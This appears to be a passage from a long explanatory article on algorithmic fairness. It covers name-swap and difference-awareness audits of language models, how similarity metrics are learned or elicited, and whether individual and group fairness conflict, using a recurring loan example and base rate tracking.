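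The term "counterfactual fairness" can cause confusion. Google uses it for the simpler comparison between two people who are identical except for their group, so a company that calls its model counterfactually fair might mean either standard.

### What a changed name changes

Kusner and colleagues describe randomizing names on job applications as changing one aspect of race, "race perception". But changing a name can change more than perceived race, because names carry other information. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested four models on 30 names with no other details. All four identified the intended race every time, but one also judged 93% of the Black names to be of lower social status, while another judged none of them that way. A difference in how a model treats two names could therefore reflect class as well as race, in proportions that vary between models.

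Names also suggest age. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) collected 300,000 responses in which six models chose between first names to complete a sentence. Gender had the largest effect on the choice, followed by age, the name's popularity, and race. An auditor who compares names without matching them on age and popularity could mistake the effect of either for racial bias.

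Adding more signals makes a résumé more realistic but makes the result harder to interpret. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men's versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the versions also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic".

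In a follow-up on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions. The man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the rest came from descriptions that could apply to anyone.

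The result also depends on which outcome is measured. In this study, GPT-4o-mini gave men's versions salaries averaging $899 higher, but Gao and colleagues found that it favored women for interviews by 1.85 points. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues found across 14.8 million prompts that even the direction of a bias can depend on which signal is used to represent the group.

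An auditor can avoid ambiguous names by stating the group outright. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues in which nine models read 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social labels. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) stated the applicant's race in a mortgage prompt and found that gaps in interest rates generally shrank when the prompt included more financial details. Karvonen and Marks found that more context had the opposite effect in hiring. Real mortgage and job applications often don't state race so directly, so a system may also react to a stated label in a way it would not in actual use.

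Some traits can't be changed on their own. Karvonen and Marks signaled race through membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown, and they acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region. If an auditor changes a job applicant's age from 25 to 60 but leaves the work experience at three years, the application will look odd. Rewriting the work history to fit would require deciding what the older applicant would have done, which again requires a causal model.

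Even a perfect swap tests only the texts the auditor supplies. Lender 1 passes despite its 48-point gap, and Duke Power's diploma rule would pass too. *PopResume* (2026) offers a partial remedy for résumé screening. Its résumés follow American population statistics, so qualifications differ between groups roughly as they do in reality. An auditor can then measure how much of a gap comes from qualifications and how much from names and addresses, although this too requires a causal model.

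### When the answer should change

A name-swap audit usually treats any systematic change in a model's answers as a fault. That is reasonable for two equally qualified job applicants, but *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fair answer sometimes has to depend on the group. For example, American law on compulsory military service applies only to men, so a model that says the same about men and women is wrong. The paper reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups identically.

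Their own test has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half of each set calls for distinguishing between two groups, and half calls for treating them the same. Four sets are descriptive, with answers based on facts such as a country's religious makeup or American law. One question asks whether a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews (it may). The other four are normative and depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. The test produces two scores:

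DiffAware = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for a distinction

CtxtAware = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions where the groups should be treated the same)

Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and distinguishes between groups in 200 of the 1,000 that do not. Its DiffAware score is 0.6 and its CtxtAware score is 600 ÷ (600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that always treats groups the same scores zero on DiffAware, below the one-third expected from guessing.

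Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on established fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models scored better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Instructions to avoid bias lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case, sometimes by making correct answers wrong. For instance, a correct answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation would change to an answer that neither sex was.

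The descriptive results are the most convincing, because a model that gets a fact wrong to sound fair has clearly failed. The normative questions are easier to dispute. One set asks whether more effort should go into recruiting Black or white Americans into occupations such as management analysis, and counts "no additional effort" as wrong if Black Americans are underrepresented. Someone who knows the figures but opposes affirmative action would get a low score. Wang, Phan and colleagues recognize that people may hold other values, and advise against averaging scores across the sets.

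The scores also depend heavily on how the researcher asks the questions. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B's DiffAware score on the affirmative action questions ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 combinations of prompts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked each model whether group membership mattered to a question before asking it to answer. For GPT-5.6-Luna, this raised DiffAware on all four normative sets, including from 17% to 42% on questions about harmful stereotypes and from 77% to 90% on affirmative action.

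Some of that gain came from drawing distinctions too often. On the affirmative action set, GPT-5.6-Luna treated group membership as relevant in 97% of cases, when it should have done so in half, and its accuracy over the whole set fell from 60% to 52%. Zhang and colleagues' experiments also complicate the finding that instructions to avoid bias cause the problem. Asking GPT-5.6-Luna the affirmative action questions a second time, with no new instruction, cut its DiffAware score from 77% to 6%, almost as much as asking again with a warning against stereotypes.

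## Who decides which people are similar?

Every method of restricting a fairness test to comparable people depends on a judgment about which differences matter. Counterpart Fairness learns a distance between people from the records, name-swap audits assume that a name is irrelevant to the job, and the loan example has so far assumed that score bands capture everything relevant.

Group metrics also require judgments about who is similar. An auditor who uses conditional parity has to choose a legitimate factor to condition on, and equalized odds treats all applicants who would repay as similar, regardless of what else is in their files. Statistical parity requires no view about any particular pair of applicants, but a regulator who objects to every gap in approval rates assumes that the groups are alike in the ways relevant to approval.

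### Metrics already in use

Dwork and colleagues wanted a public metric that reflects the truth about who is similar or, failing that, society's best approximation. They thought it could build on existing metrics, since lenders already compare people by credit score and some colleges combine test scores with grades. Part of their proposal was that institutions should publish the metrics they use.

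"Fairness Through Awareness" cites AALIM, a project that uses heart sounds, scans and doctors' reports to help cardiologists find earlier patients who resemble a new one. How similar two hearts are is at least partly a factual matter. It is harder to say what the correct answer would be for two loan applicants, particularly if one of them had fewer chances to build a credit history.

A regulator might also adjust a metric on purpose. Dwork and colleagues mention admissions offices that add points to disadvantaged students' scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Their linear program accepts any metric, so satisfying the Lipschitz condition does not show that a lender's metric is a good one.

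*Fairness Through Awareness* predicts that machine learning will help set a metric's distances within a group, but says that distances between groups might require human insight. In one version, an algorithm builds a metric for the majority, and people who know both groups then place each member of the protected group within it. In the loan example, these people would determine who has a counterpart by deciding whether a middle scorer in B belongs next to A's middle scorers or its high scorers.

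### Learning a metric from data

One way to learn a metric is to predict the outcome and call two people similar if their predictions are close. In the loan example, 83% of high scorers, 50% of middle scorers and 17% of low scorers would repay. If the distance between two people is the difference between their chances of repaying, neighboring bands are 0.33 apart instead of 0.4. Lender 1's approval rates differ by 40 points between neighboring bands, so it now violates the Lipschitz condition. The largest gap in approval rates between groups that the condition permits falls from 48 points to 40.

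This metric would repeat any unfairness in the repayment records. If B's borrowers default more often because banks charged them higher interest, the metric would count those extra defaults as a real difference between people.

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) starts instead from examples that someone has already judged comparable. One of its methods, FACE, assumes that differences among comparable people are irrelevant, so the metric should ignore them. If a regulator supplied sets of applicants with the same finances and different zip codes, the method would learn to give zip codes little weight. This automates most of the work, but a person still has to choose the examples.

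### Asking people

In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019), Christina Ilvento proposed a way to get the whole metric from human judgment. A fair-minded expert, whom Ilvento calls a human fairness arbiter, compares everyone with one representative person. The arbiter mostly judges which of two people is more like the representative, which is easier than judging how far apart two people are. The arbiter gives only a few distances as numbers.

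For the 200 loan applicants, this means estimating 199 distances instead of 19,900. The rest follow from the triangle inequality. If r is the representative, then

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)| ≤ d(x, y)

The left side can therefore serve as a cautious estimate of the distance between x and y, since a lender that obeys it also obeys the true metric. But the estimate can be much too cautious. If the representative is a middle scorer, high and low scorers are both 0.4 away, so their estimated distance from each other is zero and the lender has to treat them alike. Adding a high scorer as a second representative solves this problem.

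Ilvento's method requires the arbiter to answer every comparison correctly. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, allow for mistakes. They ask whether person i is more similar to j or to k, and assume that

P(expert chooses k) = exp(d²(i, j)) ÷ [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))]

An expert is therefore more likely to make a mistake when the two distances are nearly equal. With the distances in the loan example, an expert asked whether a high scorer is more like a middle scorer or a low scorer would choose the low scorer 38% of the time. The algorithm looks for the Mahalanobis distance that makes the answers it received most likely.

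In their tests, models trained to be fair under the learned metric were almost equally fair under the true one, with a difference of less than 1%. But the answers used to learn the metric came from a simulation in which a true metric existed. For one set of 120 invented people, the simulation supplied roughly 840,000 answers, far more than any panel could give. The tests show that the algorithm can recover an existing metric from noisy answers, but they don't show that real people's answers are based on such a metric.

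Kim, Reingold and Rothblum need only a small random sample of distances supplied by a panel, and they assume nothing about the metric's form. But they guarantee fairness only on average over large sets of pairs of people, not for each individual.

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, do not use a metric. They show people pairs of individuals and offer four answers: treat the two the same, treat the first at least as well as the second, treat the second at least as well as the first, or no constraint. An algorithm then finds the most accurate model that satisfies these answers to within a chosen tolerance. The answers don't have to be consistent, and they can require that one person be treated at least as well as another, which the Lipschitz condition never does.

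### How far people agree

Jung, Kearns and colleagues tried a simpler version of their question on 43 undergraduates. Each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data, with race shown, and said whether the two should get the same prediction. Applying the students' answers to the model reduced its accuracy by widely varying amounts. For some students, the model could become much fairer with only slightly more errors, while for others it could do no better than mix its predictions with random guesses. Even among students whose answers set about 16 constraints each, the error rate varied by nearly 8 percentage points.

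The students set 1,432 constraints in total, and a model that met about three quarters of them could be as accurate as one with no constraints. This suggests that most of the students' demands were easy to meet. Since each student saw different pairs, we can't tell from the study how often two people would agree about the same pair. Jung, Kearns and colleagues also point out that the students were not people affected by COMPAS.

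In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 20 former jurors to rate the same 200 defendants' risk of reoffending and say whether they would grant each one bail. On average, jurors would grant bail to 19% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one juror would grant it to 77% of such defendants and at least one would grant it to none. People who agree that two defendants are equally risky may still disagree about how to treat them.

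The researchers also learned metrics from risk ratings, treating defendants with similar ratings as similar. In tests on COMPAS's own scores, the better of two learned metrics got between 29% and 38% of comparisons wrong, compared with between 31% and 40% for ordinary distance. In three of the four settings they tried, this improvement was smaller than the variation in the learned metric's own results between test runs, though the researchers describe it as large.

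Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, measured how much people agree about which defendants are similar. Ten people judged 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, using profiles that left out race. Agreement on Fleiss' kappa was 0.55 for the African-American pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. People evidently share some idea of similarity, but they disagree about many pairs.

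Shah then asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents how large a gap in risk scores was acceptable between similar defendants. Agreement was lower, at 0.40 and 0.43. The typical Black respondent accepted a gap of about 4 points on a 100-point scale and the typical white respondent about 6. Opinions varied more within each panel than between the two, and the study was too small to establish a difference between the panels.

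None of these pairs compared an African-American defendant with a white one. Shah notes that rules that apply only within communities would let a system give everyone in one community a score of zero and everyone in another a score of one. Judging who in B is the counterpart of someone in A requires comparisons that this study did not collect. Shah describes the choice of panel and pairs as part of the fairness standard.

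### Who checks the metric?

Eva raises two objections to using machine learning to produce the metric. The first is that the algorithm that decides who is similar could be unfair. A regulator who tests it with the Lipschitz condition needs another metric, which may come from another algorithm, and so on. A different fairness test would avoid this regress, but the regulator would then have to explain why the Lipschitz condition applies to the lender's algorithm and not to the one that decides who is similar. Without any test, the regulator would be relying on "blind faith".

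The other objection is that many models can predict an outcome equally well while using the data in different ways, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Each model can imply a different similarity metric. Suppose one model predicts repayment from credit scores and another predicts it equally well from job histories. Two applicants with the same score but very different job histories would be counterparts under the first model but perhaps not under the second, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model.

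A lender could try to avoid the choice by satisfying every plausible metric at once, but Shah shows that this can require much larger changes to people's scores. Take four people with scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One metric requires the first two scores to be within 1/6 of each other, and likewise the last two. A second metric requires this only of the middle two. The lender can satisfy either metric alone without moving any score by more than 1/12. Satisfying both means moving some scores by 1/4, because together they require the first and last scores to be within 1/2 of each other. With n people, the largest change can be up to n − 1 times what the most demanding single metric would require.

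Dwork and colleagues suggested letting people help choose the metric used to judge them. Eva replies that someone optimistic about race relations might choose a metric that ignores racial bias, and an algorithm that discriminated against them would then count as fair. Eva also doubts that people can use their judgment to choose between equally accurate metrics in a principled way, and prefers a group standard called base rate tracking.

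The regress is a serious problem for a fully automated metric, but less so if identifiable people take responsibility for the metric and defend it with reasons, as they would a law. The Rashomon effect remains a problem even then, though it isn't specific to individual fairness. A lender also has to choose between equally accurate models when deciding whom to approve, and applicants rarely see that choice.

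### Fleisher's objections

The philosopher Will Fleisher doubts that human judges can safely supply the metric. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, he argues that combining many people's answers removes random mistakes but not biases that most of them share. If most judges underrate applicants from B, a larger panel will only estimate the biased distances more precisely.

The arbiters also need moral views before they can judge similarity. Fleisher imagines two universities with automated admissions. The first system has learned to favor white applicants, and this preference predicts success accurately because racism on campus holds Black students back. The second adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores, so a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can satisfy the Lipschitz condition with a metric that fits its own practice.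 Fleisher thinks the first is clearly worse, but that conclusion requires a moral judgment about the use of race. The rule of treating like cases alike, which Binns traces to Aristotle, doesn't specify which cases are alike.

Even a perfect similarity metric would not be enough to ensure fairness. A university that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, as does a risk tool that raises everyone's score by the same unjustified amount. Shah moved every defendant's risk score nine-tenths of the way toward 0.5. Violations of the panels' standards fell from 22% of the tested pairs to zero, yet every decision based on a 0.5 threshold stayed the same. Two similar defendants could score 0.49 and 0.51 and still get opposite decisions.

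Fleisher's most ambitious argument is that for some tasks no suitable metric exists. An admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who has a history of volunteering, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and SAT scores are the same. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, but the committee still can't decide, because so small a gain doesn't settle how to weigh service against intellectual achievement. It does, however, clearly prefer the new Claire to the old one. With B for Bridget, C for Claire and C⁺ for Claire with the higher score, a metric must satisfy

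d(C, C⁺) ≤ d(C, B) + d(B, C⁺)

Fleisher sets the distance between Bridget and each version of Claire close to zero, since the committee can't choose between Bridget and either version. But the committee can tell which version of Claire is better, so the distance between the two versions has to be larger than the other two distances combined, which the triangle inequality rules out for any metric.

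This argument assumes that people a committee can't rank are nearly identical. The committee could instead put Bridget 0.05 from either version of Claire and count 20 SAT points as 0.01, which satisfies the inequality. The metric would then permit a small difference in treatment that the committee can't justify. In a case like this, the argument is better evidence that a metric may be imprecise than that no metric is possible.

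Fleisher doesn't want to abandon individual fairness. He accepts that a similarity metric could be a useful way to collect moral judgments people have already made, and recommends using it alongside group metrics.

### Two views of the same credit scores

The computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian trace much of the disagreement about fairness to beliefs about data. They distinguish the quality a decision-maker cares about from the available measurement of it. For example, a college may want students who persevere but have only a questionnaire to measure perseverance.

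"On the (Im)possibility of Fairness" describes two worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", measurements preserve people's relative positions, so applicants with similar records really are similar. Under "we're all equal", the groups are fundamentally alike, and differences between their records come from biased measurement. A milder version of the second view accepts that the groups now differ but holds that decisions should ignore the difference because its causes were outside people's control.

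The loan example has so far followed the first view. Suppose instead that credit scores understate the ability of everyone in B by one band. That would justify the adjusted metric discussed earlier under affirmative action, and everyone in B would have counterparts one band higher in A. The table shows gaps in percentage points, A minus B, and the matched gaps weight each band by its share of B.

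| | Scores are accurate | B's scores are one band too low |
|---|---|---|
| People with no counterpart | 120 | 0 |
| Matched gap, Lender 1 | 0 | 40 |
| Matched gap, Lender 2 | −45 | −5 |
| Largest total gap the Lipschitz condition permits | 48 | 8 |

Lender 1 looked fair under the first view, but under the second it gives every applicant in B a chance 40 points lower than that of their counterparts in A. Only 8 points of its total gap now come from A having more people in the top band. Lender 2's small matched gap again averages opposite errors, because the lender favors B by 20 points in the top band and A by 5 points in the next.

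Correcting B's scores by one band doesn't make the groups fully alike. That would require the scores of 20 of B's low scorers to be two bands too low. Lender 1's entire 48-point gap would then be unequal treatment of counterparts.

Repayment records support the first view but don't settle which view is right. If B's middle scorers were as reliable as A's high scorers, about 83% of them should repay, but only half would. Someone who holds the second view can answer that repayment is a flawed measurement too, because B's borrowers may pay higher interest or have relatives with less money to help them through a bad month. The milder version of the second view doesn't dispute the repayment figures, so no amount of data could refute it.

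Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argue that no single method is right both when records are biased and when they are accurate. If the groups are alike but their records are biased, treating people with similar records similarly carries the bias into the decisions. If the records are accurate, equalizing the groups treats individuals unfairly.

### A disputed metric in public

The best reply to these objections is that a lender has a similarity metric even if it doesn't publish one. Lender 2's approval rates imply that a middle scorer in B should have a far better chance than one in A, and applicants can't challenge that rule if they can't see it. Eva's and Fleisher's objections would be much easier to make against a specific published metric than against a lender's private model.

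Publishing the metric has limits, though. A distance of 0.4 looks like a measurement even if the panel that produced it disagreed about many of the pairs. And if the regulator or the lender chooses the panel, the people affected may be able to read the metric but have no say in it.

People who disagree about the metric can still sometimes agree on whether a lender violates the Lipschitz condition. If B's scores are all one band too low, correcting them leaves the distances within B unchanged. Lender 2's 50-point gap between B's middle and low scorers therefore violates the condition either way. Lender 1 satisfies the condition if the scores are accurate and violates it if they are one band too low, so people would have to settle that question before they could agree about Lender 1.

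## Do individual and group fairness really conflict?

Binns argues that most of the apparent conflict between individual and group fairness comes from disagreements about why groups differ, such as the one over whether B's credit scores are accurate. Many computer scientists think the conflict is real and support this view with proofs.

### The case for a conflict

Binns begins with a typical complaint. An employer's hiring model favors men, so the employer adjusts it. A man who then doesn't get an interview complains that women with very similar qualifications did. The adjustment has made the groups more equal by treating some similar people differently.

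Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* that the two kinds of fairness are bound to conflict. Much like Xu and Strohmer, they reason that the smallest correction that achieves parity has to use people's group, so it treats some people with identical features differently. Multiplying every distance in the metric by a large constant wouldn't help, because the distance between these people is zero.

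In the loan example, suppose Lender 1 has to equalize its approval rates while keeping the sum of squared changes to applicants' chances as small as possible. It would lower the chance of approval by 24 points for everyone in A and raise it by 24 points for everyone in B. Both groups would then have a 50% approval rate, but a middle scorer would have a 26% chance in A and a 74% chance in B.

Parity doesn't always require this kind of inconsistency, although Benítez-Peña and colleagues say it "necessarily" does. Rules that ignore the group, such as giving everyone the same chance of a loan, can also achieve parity, but less accurately. The conflict is a three-way one between parity, the Lipschitz condition and useful predictions.

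With that qualification, the argument is sound, and it has some experimental support. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* describes a test by Zhou on the Adult census data, in which a tool that pushes groups toward parity reduced individual fairness.

### Binns's reply

Binns argues that individual and group fairness measures don't represent conflicting principles, but doesn't dispute that a lender can fail one by satisfying the other.

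Individual fairness seems to express consistency, the idea that like cases deserve like treatment. Group fairness seems to express egalitarianism, and Binns concentrates on luck egalitarianism, which holds that people should not be worse off because of circumstances they didn't choose. These principles are compatible. Suppose two students get the same exam score, but one took the exam in a second language. An egalitarian might conclude that this student is more able and adjust the similarity metric to reflect that. Decisions based on the metric would still treat like cases alike, but the two students would no longer count as alike.

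Carey and Wu take this to mean that individual and group fairness are the same idea. That goes a little further than Binns, who accepts that particular versions of the two do conflict.

Binns argues that individual fairness does not treat people as individuals. It differs from the legal ideal of individual justice, under which a judge considers each case on its own facts instead of generalizing from similar ones. An individually fair model still generalizes, because it treats everyone with the same features the same way. The 80 middle scorers in the loan example may differ in many ways that a loan officer would want to hear about, but the metric places them all at distance zero, so they are in effect a group defined by credit score. Binns suggests that people who want individual justice should perhaps reconsider using machine learning for the decision at all.

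The last step concerns practice. Imagine a college where one group of applicants has lower SAT scores than another. If the admissions panel believes that adversity costs the first group an average of 100 points, it can treat an applicant from that group with 1500 as similar to an applicant from the other group with 1600. It could also act on the same belief by requiring statistical parity. If the panel instead believes that the difference comes from personal choices, it can compare raw scores, or it can require equal calibration, which means that predicted chances match actual frequencies in each group. Binns sets out the options like this:

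| Why the groups differ | Individual standard | Group standard |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Metric using raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

On this view, the familiar conflict arises when individual fairness compares people by raw scores and group fairness requires statistical parity, because those choices reflect opposite beliefs. If individual fairness instead uses a metric adjusted for group, and group fairness requires equal calibration, the two still conflict, but the individual standard now favors the disadvantaged.

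Binns applies the same reasoning to a bank whose records show that women repay less often than men. The bank finds that its clerks were more lenient about men's deadlines, and that women were more likely to be single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it considers these causes unjust, it can adjust the women's records before comparing individuals, or reweight the data to make the groups more equal. Either way, a man may complain that he lost a loan to a less qualified woman. Individual fairness is supposed to prevent that complaint, but it no longer does once the bank adjusts the metric for the injustice.

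### Does the conflict disappear or move?

The standards in each row share a belief about why groups differ, but they aren't equivalent. The bank described earlier judges applicants only by zip code and gives everyone in A a 70% chance of repaying and everyone in B a 30% chance. Its predictions are perfectly calibrated in both groups. But middle scorers in A and B repay equally often and get predictions 40 percentage points apart, so the bank violates individual fairness under a metric that uses raw scores.

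The other row has the same problem. If B's scores are one band too low, Lender 2 satisfies statistical parity but violates the adjusted metric, because it favors B by 20 points in the top band. A lender that satisfies the adjusted metric can also miss statistical parity by up to 8 points.

Binns's example also considers only the two extremes, and most real differences probably fall between them. Suppose average SAT scores differ by 150 points and the panel attributes 100 of those to adversity, leaving a 50-point difference after the adjustment. A college that then required equal admission rates would be correcting for more injustice than it believed had occurred.

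An average correction can also be wrong for every individual. Suppose half of the applicants in the disadvantaged group lost 200 points to adversity and the other half lost none, so the average loss is 100. Adding 100 points to each of their scores corrects the group's average, but it leaves the first half 100 points too low and the second half 100 points too high.

The conflict therefore becomes a disagreement about the metric. Binns says that a rejected applicant from the advantaged group can't complain about losing out to someone with a lower raw score unless they reject the belief behind the adjustment. Many would reject it. This is still progress, because the parties would be arguing about why scores differ, which evidence can sometimes settle, instead of which formula is fairer.

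Recent papers disagree. Benítez-Peña and colleagues write that the incompatibilities are "not merely technical artifacts" and reflect deeper disagreements about values, which is almost the reverse of Binns's conclusion. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the metric is fixed in the mathematical argument, while Binns lets it change. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) calls the two kinds of fairness complementary and defines a measure of each for an imaginary set of loan applicants. But a lender may still not satisfy both measures, as Lender 1 shows.

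*FairBED* (2026) adds fairness to a method for deciding what data to collect. The choice depends on what the paper calls the context, the facts that a prediction may legitimately depend on. With an empty context, the method gives statistical parity. A richer context ensures that people who share more of these facts get the same prediction, but it also allows predictions to reflect any inequality in those facts. A lender that includes credit scores in the context can treat middle scorers alike in both groups, but has to accept whatever gap between the groups the scores produce.

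Many of the methods that Benítez-Peña and colleagues review avoid choosing. They train a model to minimize

prediction loss + λ₁ × (group unfairness) + λ₂ × (individual unfairness)

where the designer picks the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Binns objects to treating the problem as a balancing exercise before anyone has asked which injustices are at work. That is a fair criticism of a designer who hasn't thought about it. A designer who has, and who remains unsure whether B's scores are accurate, might reasonably choose a compromise.

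Poe and El Mestari argue that individual fairness is just a tool for applying a conception of fairness, not a separate conception, because someone has to decide what is fair before they can build the metric. They conclude that the field has only one conception of fairness, which is similar outcomes for different groups.

The argument's premise is convincing, but its conclusion doesn't follow. The metric doesn't have to encode group similarity, and it can even encode a directly opposed aim. A regulator who thinks loans should depend only on the chance of repayment can write that into a metric, and Lender 1's 48-point gap may then be acceptable.

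### Base rate tracking

Eva proposes to keep the idea of treating like cases alike but apply it to groups, since groups are easier to compare. Whether two groups are similar in liking the next James Bond film depends only on what share of each will like it. Nobody has to judge how similar two individual filmgoers are. Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, requires

average score in A − average score in B = base rate in A − base rate in B

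where a score is the predicted chance that someone has the trait.

In the loan example, 70% of A and 30% of B would repay, so the test requires the two groups' average predictions to differ by exactly 40 points. A model that gives each band its true chance of repaying (83%, 50% and 17%) passes the test. Eva intends the test for predictions, and notes that someone could accept a fair prediction and still favor a disadvantaged group when acting on it.

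Base rate tracking requires the difference between groups' average scores to be no greater and no smaller than the difference between their base rates. The upper limit has the same form as the Lipschitz condition, with groups in place of people and the difference in base rates as the distance. The lower limit is the group version of Eva's inverse Lipschitz condition.

The criterion counts all 120 non-comparable applicants without requiring the groups to have the same average. These applicants account for the whole 40-point difference in base rates, since middle scorers repay equally often in both groups. The criterion therefore answers part of the objection that group metrics compare people who are not comparable.

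If a model is calibrated in each group, its average score in each equals the base rate, so it satisfies base rate tracking. A model can also satisfy base rate tracking without being calibrated. If the base rates are 70% in A and 30% in B, average scores of 60% and 20% pass because the gap is still 40 points, even though both scores are 10 points too low. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that even this weaker criterion is incompatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

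A little algebra shows why. Let b be a group's base rate, s₁ the average score of its members who would repay and s₀ the average score of those who would not. The group's average score is b s₁ + (1 − b) s₀. Equalized odds makes s₁ and s₀ the same in both groups, so

difference in average scores = (b_A − b_B)(s₁ − s₀)

Suppose people who would repay have the same average score, s₁, in groups A and B, and people who would not repay have the same average score, s₀. If the groups' repayment rates are b_A and b_B, their average scores differ by (b_A − b_B)(s₁ − s₀). Base rate tracking requires this difference to equal b_A − b_B, so if the base rates differ, s₁ − s₀ must be 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, everyone who would repay must score 1 and everyone who would not must score 0, which is possible only if the model makes no errors.

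### Can group tests find the same unfairness?

Eva claims that group criteria diagnose bias at least as well as the Lipschitz condition does. The difficult case for this claim is the kind of swap mentioned earlier, which misranks individuals without changing their group's average. Suppose a model's predictions are accurate except in B, where 20 middle scorers swap predictions with 20 low scorers. The middle scorers now get 17% and the low scorers 50%. B's average is still 30%, so the predictions satisfy base rate tracking, even though 3,200 pairs of applicants violate the Lipschitz condition.

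Eva has three replies. The Lipschitz condition's success matters little until someone supplies a metric, which Eva doubts anyone can do. The swap is unfair to particular people in B but not to B as a group, since some members gain what others lose. Base rate tracking was never meant to be sufficient by itself, so an auditor should combine it with other group criteria.

That last reply works for the swap, because only about 33% of the 40 people in B with a prediction of 50% would repay, so the model is no longer calibrated. It works less well for the zip-code bank. The table shows how both models and the accurate one do on the criteria Eva mentions, assuming a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying.

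| Test | Accurate model | Swapped predictions | Zip-code bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate tracking | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Calibration in each group | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Equal overall error rates | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Equal false positive and false negative rates | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Lipschitz condition | Passes | Fails | Fails |

No group criterion in the table separates the zip-code bank from the accurate model, because the accurate model also fails the one criterion that the bank fails. Eva acknowledges that base rate tracking can miss discrimination when base rates differ, but argues that the Lipschitz condition would miss it too, because a metric built from predictive traits would tend to treat members of the two groups as dissimilar. That argument doesn't hold here, because a good metric would ignore zip code, which predicts nothing more once a lender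 knows someone's credit score.

Comparing only middle scorers would still catch the bank, but the auditor would then have to decide that applicants with the same credit score are similar, which is the kind of judgment Eva wanted to avoid.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises a more basic objection. It starts from Eva's example of a car insurance algorithm that scores drivers by credit history alone.

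| Drivers | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

The algorithm gives old and young drivers with the same credit the same score, even though old drivers are safer than young ones when both have good credit and more dangerous when both have bad credit. These errors cancel out, so Eva considers the algorithm fair to both age groups. The paper replies that a careful old driver gains nothing when the algorithm is lenient to somebody else of the same age.

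The paper traces the trouble to what philosophers call the reference class problem. Everyone belongs to many groups with different base rates, and the statistics don't determine which base rate applies to a given person. Its example is Emily, a white 20-year-old woman with a risk score of 8. For people with that score, the chance of the predicted outcome is 80% among white people, 67.5% among women, and 70% among white 20-year-old women. Similarly, B's base rate of 30% is a poor guide to a middle scorer in B, who has a 50% chance of repaying.

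Base rate tracking protects individuals less than it can seem to. If Black and white borrowers default equally often, it doesn't follow that a lender shouldn't treat a particular Black applicant as riskier than a particular white one, because that inference assumes race is the right reference class for both. Treated as a criterion only about groups, base rate tracking avoids this mistake but gives the careful old driver no protection. Eva's preference for group criteria is easiest to defend where an auditor wants to detect broad patterns and has no agreed similarity metric.

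### Evidence from two people

Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, look for a formal difference between individual and group fairness. They imagine a student who is rejected by a university and later graduates with distinction elsewhere, which suggests the university made a mistake. The student can claim the rejection was also unfair if they can point to a friend from the same school who got in with lower grades.

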